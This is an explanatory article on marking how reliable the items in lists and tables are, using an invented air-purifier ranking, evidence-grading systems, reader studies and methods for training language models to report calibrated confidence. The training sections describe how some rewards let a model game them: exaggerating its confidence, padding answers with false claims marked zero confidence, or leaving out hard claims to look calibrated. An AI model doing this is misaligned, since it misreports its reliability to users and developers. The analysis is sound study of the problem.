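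### Three findings of unequal strength

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise research on the health effects of air purifiers. The three findings below are invented.

| What the sources report | Flat bullet | Rewritten bullet |
|---|---|---|
| Six randomised trials with 1,900 adults with asthma agree that night-time symptoms fell by about 15% | Air purifiers reduce asthma symptoms. | In six randomised trials of 1,900 adults with asthma, purifiers reduced night-time symptoms by about 15%. |
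| In one survey of 800 households, owners slept 20 minutes longer by their own account, but were also richer | Air purifiers improve sleep. | In one survey of 800 households, purifier owners reported 20 minutes more sleep, but they were also richer, which might explain it. |
| Parents of 14 children reported fewer colds in one winter, with no comparison group; another small study found no difference | Air purifiers prevent colds in children. | It is unclear whether purifiers prevent colds in children: parents of 14 children reported fewer over one winter, without a comparison group, and another small study found no difference. |

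The three flat bullets make the same kind of claim, but only the first finding comes close to justifying it. The second bullet also presents a difference between households as an effect of the purifier, and the third omits a study with conflicting results.

The rewritten bullets have 16, 22 and 29 words, and the longest covers the weakest finding. A writer told to keep all bullets short and equal in length is therefore most likely to cut qualifications from the findings that need them most. If there isn't room for 29 words about colds, it is better to leave the finding out than to cut the bullet to six words.

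### Checking a summary bullet by bullet

1. Split each bullet into *atomic claims*, the smallest statements that someone can check on their own. "Purifiers are a safe and effective treatment for asthma" contains one claim about safety and another about effectiveness. Trials that measured only symptoms can support only the second.

2. Beside each claim, copy the passage that best supports it. Take it from the full text, and read the discussion as well as the abstract. If the passage supports only part of the claim, look for the rest before marking it unsupported.

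3. Compare the claim with the passage. Check that both refer to the same people, treatment, comparison and length of time. Then look for a "may" that has disappeared, an association that has become a cause, or a result that has become advice. *meta-pipe* (2026), an automated system for reviewing medical research, scans its drafts for 12 such patterns, including words like "proves" and "most effective". This kind of search is quick, but a missing "possible" leaves no word to search for, so someone still has to read the source.

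4. Search the other cited sources for evidence against the claim. The bullet about colds could match the parents' reports perfectly and still mislead, because the contrary result is in a different study.

5. Compare the bullets with one another. Give them to a colleague without the sources, and ask which has the strongest evidence and which the weakest. If the colleague can't tell, the summary has lost the differences, even if each bullet passed the earlier steps. (Where the sources use certainty grades such as GRADE, a common system for rating medical evidence, these give the right answer to compare with.)

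6. Record a verdict for each claim. A checklist for AI judges in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) asks whether a summary as a whole preserves its negations, conditions, qualifiers and exceptions. That is a good question, but a single "no" doesn't tell an editor which bullet to correct. It also helps to have a second person check a sample. Singha Roy and colleagues' two human raters gave the same score to only 58% of claims, although they were within one point of each other on 96%.

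7. Restore the missing words, weaken the claim or delete it. If a model does the rewriting, give it the full documents and name the details it must keep, such as the population, the type of study and any disagreement. Then repeat the check on the new version, because the model may drop a different qualification this time.

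## Choosing what to show beside each item

After running these checks, the writer needs to tell the reader which ranks are reliable, which cells are guesses and which bullets rest on one small study. The writer first has to decide whether the answer should be a list at all, then what a mark beside an item would mean, and only then whether the mark should be a traffic light, a row of stars or something else.

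### Whether to use a list at all

If every item has the same weakness, one sentence above the list can cover it. If the reservations are longer than the items, as with the finding about colds in children, a paragraph has more room for them. If the items divide cleanly into established and tentative ones, two groups with headings can replace a column of marks. Marks on individual items are most useful when readers want to compare items side by side and the support varies in more ways than two headings can express.

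Grouping items can still imply equal confidence within each group. Under the heading "not independently tested", purifiers C, D and E would look equally doubtful, although C's 15-minute figure comes from a seller who may have measured it and E's 20-minute figure is a guess.

A writer could also drop the weak items. *Communicating Data Quality in On-Demand Curation* (Kumari, Achmiz and Kennedy, 2016) describes this as common in databases that hold uncertain data, where a query returns only what is certain, but argues that it makes the results much less useful. A user who saw only A and B wouldn't learn that D exists and might be worth testing.

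They also distinguish doubts about a row, a value and the whole table, which helps in deciding where to put a mark. If nobody knows whether product E is still on sale, the mark belongs beside its name. If only its time is doubtful, the mark belongs beside the time. If the assistant may have missed some products, the warning belongs under the list, because it applies to the whole list. *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (Garro, Wisbar and colleagues, 2026) reports that data journalists have the same difficulty with war maps, because readers may assume that the map shows every battle.

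AI developers publish some guidance on these choices. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) introduces the current version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version drops much of the detailed style guidance, which presumably leaves more of the choice between a table, bullets and a paragraph to the model. One of the five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America summarises as being "truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about".

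OpenAI also wants its models to look past the literal request. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an instruction for the model to consider "how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences" or a chance to think again. Someone who asks for the five fastest purifiers would probably also want to know that laboratories have tested only two of them. An earlier update, dated to August in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A request to rank five products by speed has such a premise, that somebody knows all five speeds.

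Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its model Claude. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists "Calibrated" among the honesty properties the constitution covers. Calibration alone wouldn't fix the purifier list, because a well-calibrated model can still lack discrimination. *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", so these documents are evidence of what the companies want rather than of what a given answer contains.

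### What the mark should mean

A mark beside an item could show the probability that the item is correct, the strength of the evidence, the type of source, or how many sources agree. The table below shows all four for the purifiers. The probabilities are invented, and "correct" means within two minutes of the true time. Suppose that fan size predicts these times fairly well, that sellers tend to exaggerate how well their products perform, and that ten shopping sites have copied the seller's figure for C.

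| Product | Probability of being correct | Strength of evidence | Type of source | Sources that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12 minutes | 95% | Strong | Independent laboratories | 4 of 4 |
| B: 14 minutes | 75% | Limited | Independent laboratory | Only one |
| C: 15 minutes | 40% | Weak | Seller | 11 of 11 |
| D: 17 minutes | 60% | Indirect | Inference from a similar model | None to compare |
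| E: 20 minutes | 15% | None | Guess | None to compare |

The columns put the products in different orders. D is more likely to be correct than C, although nobody has measured D. C has more agreeing sources than A, although all eleven go back to one seller. If the writer gives D three stars out of five because it is probably about right, a reader who takes stars to mean evidence will think that somebody tested D. If the stars stand for agreement, C gets the most. The types of source, such as a seller or an inference, can't be ranked on a scale.

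Combining the columns into one score would hide the differences again. C and D could easily get the same total, but a user would respond to C by looking for an independent test and to D by checking whether the similar model really is similar.

A probability also depends on how the writer words the item. "E: 20 minutes" may be only 15% likely to be correct, while "E: between 10 and 40 minutes" could be 90% likely on the same evidence. Anyone who shows a probability therefore has to say what counts as correct, or a writer can raise the number just by being vaguer.

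Language models do not reliably separate probability from strength of evidence, at least when they express them in words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested this with nine models and a set-up much like the two urns. They simulated forecasts that differed in the probability of an event, from 5% to 95%, and in the number of observations notionally behind the forecast, from 50 to 950. For each forecast, they gave a model 100 simulated probabilities and asked it to pick one of seven terms for likelihood, such as "very likely", and one of seven for certainty, such as "somewhat uncertain".

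The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model uses stronger words for higher values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. The models mostly chose middling terms such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the data. They did no better when given the likelihood and the amount of data directly, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

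The scoring method partly explains the low scores. It deducts points for leaving any of the seven terms unused, but even with 50 observations the simulated probabilities have a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points, which it would be odd to call "completely uncertain". When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the answers against the spread of the forecasts instead of the amount of data, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

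The best label to start with is usually the type of source. A reader can check "one laboratory test", but "75%" is somebody's estimate and doesn't deserve much weight unless that person has a record of accurate estimates. A count of agreeing sources can mislead unless the writer has traced them to separate origins. Readers often most want to know how strong the evidence is, but two writers will grade the same evidence differently unless they follow written rules.

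### Rules that institutions already follow

Medicine has such rules in GRADE, the system for rating evidence mentioned earlier. Reviewers who use it make a summary-of-findings table with a row for each outcome, where they rate the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence on the same treatment can have a high rating for its effect on symptoms and a very low one for its effect on survival.

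Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. Reviewers lower the rating for flaws in the studies' design, inconsistent results, only indirectly relevant evidence, imprecise estimates, or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can raise it, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it. Footnotes give the reason for each change, so a reader who disagrees with a rating can see which change they dispute.

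In the invented research on air purifiers, the asthma result from six trials would start with a GRADE rating of high, and the sleep result from the household survey would start at low. But GRADE doesn't fully separate the strength of evidence from probability. Its "very low" rating means that the true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate, and limited evidence doesn't always justify that conclusion. For example, the estimate for product D has no direct evidence behind it but may well be about right.

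The climate panel's guidance note keeps more of the information separate. Report authors first describe the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, which gives nine combinations. "Limited evidence, high agreement" is a valid description, and it lets readers see that the agreement may mean little. The authors then convert the pair into a level of confidence if they can, and add a probability only when the evidence allows it. They also have to keep a traceable account of how they reached each judgment. They should present findings with low or very low confidence only for areas of major concern, and explain why they present them. Under that rule, the guess about product E would not be in the list.

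Statistical agencies use numerical thresholds, which software can apply to thousands of cells. The Australian Bureau of Statistics compares an estimate's standard error with the estimate itself:

$$\text{relative standard error} = \frac{\text{standard error}}{\text{estimate}} \times 100\%.$$

The Australian Bureau of Statistics puts one asterisk on estimates with a relative standard error between 25% and 50%, to advise caution, and two on those above 50%, which it considers too unreliable for general use. For years, Statistics Canada printed an E beside estimates from its community health survey with relative standard errors between 16.6% and 33.3%, and printed an F in place of estimates with larger errors. An estimate with a relative standard error of 40% would therefore have appeared with one asterisk in Australia and not at all in Canada. Because the thresholds are conventions, a table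 that uses them has to state them.

Relative thresholds work badly for percentages. If 1% of people have a disease, with a standard error of half a percentage point, the relative standard error is 50%. For the 99% who don't have it, the standard error is the same, but the relative standard error is only 0.5%. A relative threshold would flag the first figure but not the second, although they contain the same information. The US National Center for Health Statistics therefore uses the width of the confidence interval to decide whether to publish a percentage. If the sample is large enough, it prints any percentage whose interval is no more than 5 points wide and withholds any whose interval is 30 points or wider. Between those limits, it compares the width with the percentage itself.

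These flags cover only random error. With the standard errors assumed earlier, product A would have a relative standard error of about 4% and B one of about 7%, so neither would get an asterisk. C, D and E have no standard error, so a program that only flags cells above a threshold would leave them unmarked, and the three worst figures in the table would look as reliable as the best. The rule has to flag cells with an unknown standard error too.

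### How readers respond to different marks

Kumari and colleagues tested four ways of marking uncertain cells in a small table. Their 14 participants, mostly computer science students, saw ratings of three products from three sources on a scale of 1 to 5, and ranked the products by preference. The researchers generated the ratings so that most people would arrive at the same order, whether they used the average or the best two of the three ratings. They then marked two to four of the nine ratings as uncertain, choosing cells so that anyone who ignored those cells would rank the products roughly at random, which gives the expected order only 17% of the time.

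| Mark on the uncertain ratings | Rankings in the expected order |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Interval, such as 4.5 ± 0.5 | 89% |
| Asterisk | 73% |
| Red cell | 56% |
| Red text | 45% |

The researchers explained that the asterisk, the red text and the red cell all meant the value was uncertain, but people reacted to them differently. Most participants said they ignored the values in red cells except to break ties. About half had a strong negative reaction to the colour, and some said the red boxes scared them. Participants were more likely to ask for information when they saw the asterisk, though that may be because the trials ran in a fixed order and many participants saw it first.

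When shown intervals, some participants checked whether the uncertainty was large enough to change their ranking, while others cautiously used the bottom of the range. Participants took about the same amount of time with each kind of mark.

A lower figure in the table means that the mark had a stronger effect, not that the result was worse. A strong effect is useful if the marked values are nearly worthless, but harmful if they are only slightly imprecise. The study couldn't show whether people discounted the values by the right amount, because the label "uncertain" didn't specify how uncertain they were.

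The study was also very small. Participants did either one round or five, so there were at most 70 rankings for each kind of mark, and rankings by the same person aren't independent. Even if they were, the 11-point difference between red text and red cells would be only about 1.3 standard errors. The difference between red text and asterisks is harder to attribute to chance. A cautious designer could conclude that red is too strong for a second-best figure, such as product B's single test.

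Readers may not know what an interval's range covers. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results*, compared two common kinds. A 95% confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated an average. A 95% prediction interval shows where an individual result is likely to fall, and is much wider when individuals vary. People who saw confidence intervals underestimated how much individual outcomes varied, overestimated the treatment's effect, and were willing to pay more for it than people who saw prediction intervals.

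Product A has both kinds. Its four tests average 12 minutes, with a standard deviation assumed to be 1 minute, so the confidence interval for the average is

$$12 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 11 \text{ to } 13,$$

while the prediction interval for one more test is

$$12 \pm 1.96 \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{4}} \approx 10 \text{ to } 14.$$

A buyer who sees "11–13 minutes" may think the purifier is faulty if it takes 14. "Most tests should take 10 to 14 minutes" is a few words longer but makes the meaning clear. This range is closer to what the buyer wants to know, though it comes from laboratory tests and may not hold in a bedroom with the door open.

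Marks carry different amounts of information, so the best one depends on the item. A number or an interval suits an item based on measurements. A short phrase such as "seller's figure" suits an item whose weakness can't be expressed as a standard error. Colour can draw attention to a phrase but is a poor substitute for one, since readers have to guess how serious a problem red indicates, and some can't distinguish it from green.

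### The case for leaving marks out

Authors who know about uncertainty still usually leave it out. Hullman (2019), in *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, looked at 612 charts published in a single month by news organisations, survey institutes and statistical bodies. Readers were meant to draw inferences from 449 of them, but only 14 showed any uncertainty. She also surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others, and interviewed 13 influential designers. Nearly half of those surveyed had planned or tried to show uncertainty in a chart during the previous year and then left it out. Among the 85 who gave reasons for such decisions, 62% did not want to confuse or overwhelm viewers, 47% had no information about the uncertainty, 26% did not know how to calculate it, and 17% did not want the data to look questionable. (She recruited the survey respondents on Twitter, so they were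 probably keener on uncertainty than most.)

The 11 data journalists in a workshop that Garro and colleagues ran in Germany were concerned about clutter. An election chart with a line for each party becomes unreadable when every line has a shaded band and the bands overlap. Garro and colleagues suggest showing uncertainty explicitly only where it substantially affects how readers interpret the story. If one party is far ahead, a short note is enough, but if the race is close, the ranges are central to the story. They also suggest showing a brief explanation first and the details on request, which an AI assistant could easily do.

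That advice works only if somebody applies it consistently. One journalist at the workshop said their team had played down overlapping ranges because it wanted to show that one party was ahead, though the overlap cast doubt on that lead. A journalist told Hullman, sarcastically, that their newspaper showed uncertainty only when it wanted to conclude the opposite. Another author had left uncertainty out because the "data wasn't reliable and uncertainty seemed too big". The statistical agencies avoid this by setting their thresholds before they see which figures will fail. Someone who writes product comparisons could likewise decide in advance to add a note to every figure that hasn't been independently tested.

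Showing uncertainty can reduce readers' trust, but the effect seems to be small. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. The verbal versions were vague statements that the true number could be higher or lower. The result may not apply to a label like "one laboratory test", which gives readers specific information about the evidence.

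Garro and colleagues cite another study that found that showing uncertainty can reduce trust in data, particularly when the uncertainty is high. That reduction may be appropriate. A user who trusts product C's time less after learning that it comes from the seller has understood the note. It would be a problem if the note also made the user trust product A less without reason, and experiments on single facts can't detect that effect.

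Some authors argue that error bars are themselves ambiguous, so adding them only gives readers another thing to misunderstand. Hullman replies that leaving them out doesn't make readers stop estimating uncertainty. In her account, people who look at a chart compare it with what they would expect to see by chance. If the chart doesn't show how much the numbers vary, they have to make up an amount. Consider two readers of the lines for A and B, which are 2 minutes apart. If a reader assumes that each time has a standard error of $s$ minutes, the gap measured in standard errors is

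$$\frac{14 - 12}{\sqrt{s^2 + s^2}}.$$

A reader who assumes a margin of half a minute gets 2.8, a clear difference, while one who assumes 3 minutes gets 0.5, which is no clear difference. Printing the margin doesn't guarantee that both will read it correctly, as Hullman admits, but it means they don't have to guess it. Her argument rests on logic rather than experiments. It would fail if a badly chosen interval misled readers more than their own guesses did, and the results on confidence intervals suggest this is possible.

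Missing data is a weaker excuse for leaving uncertainty out of a list than out of a chart, because a writer can put "no test found" beside product D without calculating anything. Among chart makers who gave reasons for leaving uncertainty out, nearly half had no data on it, and one designer worried about putting a number on it and getting that wrong too.

The hardest objection to answer is that competitors may not show their uncertainty. One of Hullman's respondents said that politicians wouldn't accept their work because other analysts never mention uncertainty, "so my more robust visualizations appear less valid if I am transparent." Similarly, an assistant that marks its weak items may look less capable than a rival that marks none, even if the rival is guessing more. Choosing different symbols doesn't solve this problem. GRADE and the climate panel's terms avoid it because everyone who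 writes for the same readers has to use them, but AI assistants have no such shared rule.

### The purifier list with its support shown

Here is the original answer again, with its support shown:

> No laboratory has compared all five products, so this is not a full ranking.
>
> Independently tested (too close to put in order):
>
> - Product A: about 12 minutes (four laboratory tests agree)
> - Product B: about 14 minutes (one laboratory test)
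>
> Not independently tested:
>
> - Product C: 15 minutes, according to the seller
> - Product D: perhaps 17 minutes, judging by the fan size of a similar model; no test found
> - Product E: not enough evidence for an estimate
>
> This search may have missed other suitable products.

The notes describe sources because those are the facts the assistant has. They leave out percentages because nobody has checked how often this assistant is right when it gives a figure of 75%. A list of five items doesn't need colour, and the words will still be there if the user copies the list into an email.

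The assistant removed Product E's number because it was a guess with no basis, which gives readers nothing to use. Labelling it "20 minutes (guess)" would have been honest, but readers tend to remember a number and forget the label. Product D keeps its estimate because readers can judge the reasoning behind it.

If the user wants a table, the same information fits in two columns, one for the time and one headed "Basis". A program that receives the answer needs separate fields for the value, the type of source and the number of independent tests. If it receives "15 minutes, according to the seller" in a single text field, a later program may keep the 15 and discard the rest.

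## Estimating support and training models to report it

The rewritten purifier list gives no percentages. A developer who wants to add them can have a separate program score each item, or train the model to write its own scores. A separate program works with almost any assistant but has to query models several times for each answer. A trained model adds scores as it writes, with almost no extra computation, but training it takes thousands of checked examples.

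### From an answer to scored claims

Most scoring programs split the answer into atomic claims, gather evidence or repeated samples for each claim, turn the results into a score, and attach the score to the item that contains the claim.

Splitting an answer into claims is hard because each claim has to make sense by itself. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a model that was asked to continue the series hydrogen, lithium, boron and produced the claim "The series starts with the first three elements in the periodic table", with a confidence of 0.99. A checker who sees only that sentence can't tell which series it means. The claim is also false, since the second element is helium. Similarly, "2. Product B: 14 minutes" has to become at least three claims: B clears smoke in 14 minutes, B is slower than A, and B is faster than C.

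Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, published in August, give a formula for the score:

$$\text{conf}(c) = \alpha \cdot \text{freq}(c) + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{ver}(c).$$

- $\text{freq}(c)$ is the share of repeated answers to the same question that contain claim $c$.
- $\text{ver}(c)$ is a verifier's score from 0 to 1. For models that return only text, it comes from a 14-level verbal scale of how decisive the model is about the claim. For open models, it is the average probability the model gave to the words in the claim.
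- $\alpha$, also from 0 to 1, sets how much the frequency counts. Abbasli and colleagues tuned it for each model on questions kept out of the test.

Suppose 9 of 10 repeated answers give 15 minutes for purifier C, but the verifier scores the claim at only 0.4 because the figure comes from the seller. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the confidence is 0.65. With $\alpha = 0.8$, it is 0.80, and the doubt about the seller's figure has little effect. The last step calibrates the scores using questions with known answers.

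On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the average gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy was 0.6 percentage points with Abbasli and colleagues' method, compared with 9.0 for a simple baseline. But the confidence scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the tuned $\alpha$ was 1, so the verifier did not affect the scores. For Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 20.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the baseline, and Mistral 7B also did worse. Abbasli and colleagues write that their method improved on the baseline for every model, but their own figures show that it did not for Llama or Mistral.

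On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4o's gap rose to 41 points. A model that has learned a myth as fact will repeat it in every sample, then mark it correct when checking its own answers. Having a second model cross-examine the first reduced the gap to 11 points.

A similar problem occurs in document extraction. *Beyond Logprobs* points out that a model copying a badly scanned number can assign a high probability to every digit and still be wrong, because the error was in the scan. The paper's system therefore also uses image quality and the value's position on the page. A score for purifier C likewise needs information from outside the model, such as whether any laboratory has published a test.

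### Scores for lists, tables and data fields

How often a model repeats an answer is a poor measure of confidence for lists, because a question that calls for a list usually has many good answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for an over-the-counter headache drug. If 6 of 20 answers name acetaminophen and 12 name ibuprofen, acetaminophen gets a confidence of 0.3, although it is a correct answer. The paper's test used 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48% to 62%, while its confidence, measured by agreement among its answers, fell from 51% to 36%.

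Their remedy adds the probabilities of several sampled answers. The sum helps estimate whether a single reply will be correct, but a list of five products needs five separate scores. Asking the model whether each product is a correct answer fits a list better. In the same experiment, confidence from this kind of question fell only from 79% to about 75%, though it was generally worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

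Ranked lists also need a score for each position. In *EviRank*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model ranking groceries assigned probabilities of mostly 0.05 to 0.15 even to correct items in first place, and only slightly lower ones further down. They combined three of the model's internal signals into a score and trained it to approach $1/\log_2(p+1)$ when the correct item was at position $p$, which gives a target of 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. Yan and colleagues say that the score measures the reliability of a position, not the probability that an item is correct. Since the target depends only on position, a program could match it perfectly without using any evidence about a particular item.

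For questions about tables, checking whether a model's answers agree seems to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones better than asking the model to rate its answers. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) compared five scoring methods on questions about supplied tables. When models rated their own answers, a correct answer got a higher score than a wrong one in 42% to 76% of comparisons, where 50% is chance. Methods that checked whether answers stayed the same achieved 78% to 86%. One of these methods supplies the same table in four file formats and counts how many of the answers agree.

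*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) describes CONSTRUCT, a system that scores each field of a data record. CONSTRUCT sends the source and the finished record to a verifier model five times, with different instructions. Some calls rate the whole record, some rate every field, and some list the fields that look wrong. In the paper's example, an invoice is dated February 12 and totals $1,530.00, but the record contains February 31 and $1,530.50. The date scores 0.03 and the total 0.16, while the correct vendor and currency score 0.99 and 0.98.

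CONSTRUCT rates a whole record by the harmonic mean of its field scores, which drops sharply if any one score is low. For those four fields, the harmonic mean is about 0.10, while the ordinary average is 0.54. A list item with several claims needs similar treatment, because the item is correct only if every claim is correct.

Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, the company behind CONSTRUCT, and report that it finds errors better than existing methods. They designed the scores to put likely errors first in a reviewer's queue, so a score of 0.16 doesn't mean the total has a 16% chance of being right.

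### Why a squared-error reward favours honest reports

Training a model to write its own scores requires a reward that pays for honesty. Take a claim that is 50% likely to be true, and charge the model the squared difference between its reported confidence and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Reporting 0.9 costs, on average,

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.9)^2 + 0.5 \times (0 - 0.9)^2 = 0.41,$$

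while reporting 0.5 costs 0.25. More generally, if the claim is true with probability $q$ and the model reports $p$, the average cost is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The model's report doesn't affect the first term. The second is zero only when $p = q$, so the honest report always has the lowest expected penalty.

Some reasonable-looking rewards encourage a model to misreport its confidence. This happens if the penalty is the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), rather than the square of that difference. For a claim that is 60% likely to be true, the average penalty is then 0.48 if the model honestly reports 0.6 but only 0.40 if it reports 1, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

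A logarithmic penalty, $-\ln p$ for a true claim and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a false one, also favours honest reports, but it is larger for confident errors than the squared penalty. For the 50% claim, reporting 0.99 gives an average penalty of 0.49 under the squared rule, about twice that of the honest report. Under the logarithmic rule, the average penalty is 2.31, more than three times the honest report's 0.69.

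### LoVeC: a score after every sentence

In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence.

1. **Data.** They used WildHallucinations, a collection of 7,919 people, places and other subjects that users had mentioned to chatbots. They kept 80% for training. The model wrote a paragraph about each subject.

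2. **Labels.** GPT-4o compared each sentence with the top ten Google results for the subject and graded its accuracy from 0 to 10. For 312 sentences, its grades had a correlation of 0.88 with the average of two human annotators, who had a correlation of 0.91 with each other.

3. **Worked examples.** The model first learned the format by imitating paragraphs whose scores matched the accuracy grades.

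4. **Further training.** One version used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. Both answers had the same sentences, but one had the graded scores and the other had random wrong ones. Another version used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to a question and learns to favour those with above-average rewards. The reward was mainly logarithmic, with a small bonus for accurate sentences. A frozen copy of the model did the fact-checking for GRPO, because using GPT-4o throughout would have cost too much.

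The main comparison was with LUQ, which scores sentences by how well they agree with repeated answers. These are the results for Llama on the held-out subjects, as percentages:

| Method | Squared error | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Correlation of confidence with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.8 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| LUQ | 14.5 | 21.5 | 56.8 |
| Worked examples only | 9.1 | 15.2 | 51.1 |
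| With GRPO | 5.7 | 2.5 | 57.0 |
| With DPO | 6.0 | 5.0 | 60.4 |

The untrained model looks well calibrated, but its scores are almost useless for telling which sentences are right. Its calibration was probably luck, since the gap was 24 points on biographies. LUQ's scores are better at separating right sentences from wrong ones, but they are poorly calibrated. The model trained with GRPO was much better calibrated than LUQ but only slightly better at ranking sentences. Averaging LUQ's scores with those from the DPO version raised the correlation by about another five points.

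LoVeC was about 20 times faster than LUQ. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewards based on plain and squared differences, but the logarithmic reward worked best.

When the GRPO version of the model had no access to its scores for earlier sentences, the correlation fell from 57% to 43%. Each score apparently serves as a reference point for the next, so an item's score in a list might depend on which items come before it.

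### CURE: calibration before accuracy

Liu and Wang's system, CURE, scores atomic claims instead of sentences. The model first reasons about the question and its confidence in each fact, then lists claims, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1. Liu and Wang trained it in three stages, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B.

1. **Format.** The model imitated 2,987 worked examples. A tool called VeriScore checked each claim against retrieved evidence, and a larger model corrected the confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. A round of GRPO on 4,000 questions then rewarded claims that answered the question, made sense alone and matched the model's reasoning.

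2. **Calibration.** The model answered each question four times, and the training set kept the answer with the worst squared error. The larger model corrected its confidences without changing its claims. DPO then taught the model to prefer the corrected version.

3. **Accuracy.** GRPO gave each correct claim a reward of 0.4 and each incorrect one −0.6. The reward affected only the words of the claims, so this stage could not directly alter the confidences learned in the second.

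In the final answer, CURE drops claims with a confidence below 0.8 and prints the confidence beside each remaining claim. The table compares CURE with L2RF, an earlier method that rewards accuracy without requiring confidence estimates. The last two columns show how often a correct claim gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one.

| Test | Accurate claims, L2RF | Accurate claims, CURE | Correct claim scored higher, untrained | Correct claim scored higher, CURE |
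|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 54.1% | 66.7% |
| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 59.1% | 66.9% |
| Biographies | 47.1% | 65.9% | 69.1% | 67.6% |

The gains in accuracy are large, though some may come from dropping doubtful claims. However, a correct claim got higher confidence than an incorrect one only about two times in three, and on biographies the trained model's confidences were slightly worse than the untrained model's.

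Training for accuracy and calibration together worked less well. When Liu and Wang added a squared-error score to the accuracy reward, about 95% of the confidences rose above 0.9. As the model improved, most of its claims were correct, so high confidence usually scored well. GRPO also compares whole answers, which differ more in how many claims are right than in how well the confidences fit those claims. The pairs in the second stage avoid this problem because both answers make the same claims and differ only in the confidences and the reasoning behind them.

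The combined reward also has a flaw that Liu and Wang don't discuss. Each claim earns 1 point if true, plus 1 minus the squared error of its stated confidence, minus a fixed penalty. With their usual penalty of 0.6, a false claim with a confidence of 0 earns $0 + 1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. A model could raise its reward by padding an answer with false claims and giving each a confidence of 0.

### What can go wrong during training

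A squared-error reward trains the model to report the probability that a claim will be labeled true, which can differ from the probability that it is true if the labels contain errors. Suppose a checker gives the wrong label 10% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. A claim that is 95% likely to be true then gets a "true" label with probability $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$, so the model learns to report 0.86.

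Real errors are less evenly spread. Some checkers count a claim as wrong when they can't find evidence for it, which trains the model to report low confidence in obscure facts even when they are true. The reference answers for structured data may also be unreliable. Goh and Mueller found major errors in every existing dataset they examined, so they built four cleaner ones.

Other claims have no correct label. Labelling "Product A is the best purifier" true or false would teach the model one annotator's taste. CURE's first stage discourages claims that nobody could check. That is reasonable for biographies, but many people ask for a list because they want a recommendation. Developers would have to replace "best" with something testable in the training data or leave the claim unscored.

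A model can also look better calibrated by avoiding difficult items. Suppose four claims are each 95% likely to be true and a fifth is 50% likely. If the model reports those probabilities, its average squared error is 0.088. Leaving out the fifth claim lowers the average to 0.048, but the reader learns less.

LoVeC averages its reward over sentences in this way, so Zhang and colleagues checked for the problem. Trained models wrote about as much as before, and the share of accurate content rose only from 72% to 73% or 74%. This is reassuring, but a model could write just as much while replacing a date of birth with a safer remark about someone's fame. Liu and Wang used a better test for CURE, comparing its answers with reference lists of facts that a good answer should contain. Its answers included about as many of these facts as the untrained model's.

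CURE's accuracy reward builds in a similar choice. If a claim has probability $q$ of being true, including it earns $0.4q - 0.6(1-q) = q - 0.6$ on average, so the model gets the most reward by leaving out claims that are less than 60% likely to be true. A user who wants tentative leads might prefer a lower threshold.

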